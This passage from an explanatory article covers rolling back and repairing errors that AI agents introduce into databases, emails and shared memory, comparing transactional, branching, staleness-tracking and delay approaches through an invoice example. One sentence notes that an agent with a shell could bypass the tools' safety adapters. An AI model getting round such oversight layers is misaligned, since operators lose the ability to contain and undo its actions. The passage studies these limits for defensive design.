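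All this depends on support from the tools and the orchestrator. Each tool needs an adapter that lists the resources a call touches, classifies its effect, and gives the call a key so that a retry doesn't repeat it. Reversible tools also need a compensating action. The orchestrator has to declare when a transaction is complete. In tests with faulty declarations, listing too few resources led to 66 conflicts in 200 trials, and a wrong effect type let 17 of 200 irreversible effects escape. An agent with a shell could bypass the adapters. If a transaction contains two emails and the second fails, the first has already been sent.

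Atomix would probably not have protected A. The invoice tool accepted the 7,000, so that transaction would have committed normally, and so would the email's transaction the next morning. Mohammadi and colleagues leave it to developers to check the content before a transaction commits. A rule that stopped any tenfold increase in an invoice would have caught the error.

### Working on a branch

Another way to keep an agent's changes separate is to let it work on a branch, a private version of the data. Programmers do this routinely with source code, but an agent's task may involve a database, files and a search index together. Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues built a layer that creates one branch across several such stores (*CHRONOS*, 2026).

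Chronos doesn't copy the data when it creates a branch. Each branch owns a range of whole numbers and reads at one point in that range, and each version of a record is visible over a range. Suppose the agent's branch reads at point 2 and the main branch at point 40. After the agent changes i2 on its branch, the database holds three entries:

| Amount of i2 | Visible from | Up to, but not including |
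|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1 | 2 |
| 7,000 | 2 | 40 |
| 700 | 40 | 100 |

The agent sees 7,000, while everyone on the main branch still sees 700. Chronos only has to add one condition to each table that a query reads:

low ≤ read point < high, and the version isn't marked as deleted.

Before merging the branch, a clerk can view the differences, which would show that i2 went from 700 to 7,000. Deleting the branch removes the error from every participating store without tracing. If the clerk accepts the changes, Chronos saves them in all the stores but keeps them hidden. It then makes them visible together by updating one central record, so nobody can see a new summary beside an old invoice.

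In tests with PostgreSQL, DuckDB and the Qdrant search database, Chronos was 3.4 to 17.9 times faster than the next-best versioned system. It was 1.12 to 1.75 times slower than the same databases without versioning. In a test that creates many branches, it was 16.7 times faster than making full copies of a PostgreSQL database. The computing operations group of CMS, a particle physics experiment at CERN, uses Chronos to manage agents' knowledge and to test data changes.

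Chronos works with existing databases, but at least one of them must support transactions. Every record needs a permanent key, and the stores must be able to filter on the added ranges. Every query to a managed table also has to go through Chronos, because a nightly job that read the table directly would find all three entries for i2 and add them up. An outside website or mail server has no branches, so the email would still have to wait until after the merge.

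### Fresh, possibly stale or undecidable

Once people have merged a change and built on it, they need to know which saved results are still valid. Zhang's three verdicts serve this purpose. A result is "fresh" if the record shows that nothing it depends on has changed, "possibly stale" if something may have changed, and "undecidable" if the record is too incomplete to tell. After the clerk corrects i2, the verdicts could be:

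| Saved result | What the record contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| B's total | Depends on i3 only | Fresh |
| A's total | Depends on i1 and i2 | Possibly stale |
| Summary | Depends on the hold on A | Possibly stale |
| An old note about A | Its sources have expired | Undecidable |

The system may mark a valid result as possibly stale, but it must never mark a changed one as fresh. To ensure this, it records everything a result might depend on, including the model and tool versions. After a model upgrade, it would therefore mark every summary from the old model as possibly stale.

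Refreshing every result that might be affected creates unnecessary work for staff. Suppose an agent keeps 1,000 customer summaries, and the company corrects five invoices a day, each for a different customer. If every summary is linked to its own customer's invoices, only five summaries need refreshing each day. If the record shows only that each summary used the invoices table, all 1,000 need refreshing. Zhang notes that refreshing selected results is better than recomputing everything only if the lineage is precise enough.

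Refreshing too much model-written text can also do harm. A database can adjust a total by subtracting the old amount and adding the new one, but Zhang points out that there is no such rule for a model's summary, so the model has to rewrite it. If one rewrite in 200 introduces a mistake, refreshing all 1,000 summaries daily creates about five new mistakes a day, as many as the invoices corrected.

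### Delay or repair

Delaying an effect helps only if somebody finds the error in the meantime. If the company had held every email for two hours, the notice to A would have gone out at 11:17. But the company learned of the error because A phoned about that email. During the delay, something else would have had to reveal the mistake, such as a rule about unusual amounts or a clerk reading the hold list.

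A clerk could instead approve every invoice change before it takes effect, which would have kept all six items from being affected. But at a minute each, reviewing 200 changes a day would take more than three hours, and the clerk might still miss a wrong amount that looked plausible.

Selective repair can fix errors discovered weeks later, but only if the system keeps detailed logs throughout that time. This adds overhead even when nothing goes wrong, such as the 19% to 30% in Aire. Repair also does not undo what people did in response to the error. It therefore makes sense to delay the few effects that nobody can undo, such as emails and payments, and to rely on repair for internal data.

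The two approaches work better together. Suppose a clerk corrects i2 at 10:00, before the scheduled email to A is sent. If the record links the email to i2, the hold becomes possibly stale and the software can stop the email. Without that link, the email would go out with the wrong information.

### Errors that other agents have learned

Correcting i2 doesn't remove what agents have stored about it. Suppose the second agent saved "A owes 7,400" in a memory that several agents share, and a third agent turned this into a rule to ask A for payment in advance. The rule doesn't mention i2 or any amount. Even if someone deletes the memory, the third agent will keep asking A to pay in advance.

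*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers on agents that change their own memories, skills and rules. Most of the papers deal with what agents may store and use, or with containing a problem locally. Evidence on repairing everything derived from an error "remains sparse". Tests that let agents continue learning after a repair are also scarce. *Always-On Agents* likewise found little work on rollback.

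Chen and colleagues explain that recovery is harder to demonstrate than an attack because one successful path is enough to show that an attack works, while a repair has to cover every place where the bad information could become active again. Checking only whether the agents stopped emailing A doesn't show whether the rule about advance payment still exists.

To list the descendants, the company needs to know which memory entries an agent had in its context when it created a rule. Zhang cites agent memory systems that already pass a retraction on to derived records, but these systems can reach only the descendants in the record. The company could also test the repair by giving each agent several routine tasks about A, letting it save new memories, and checking weeks later whether the old total or the rule has come back.
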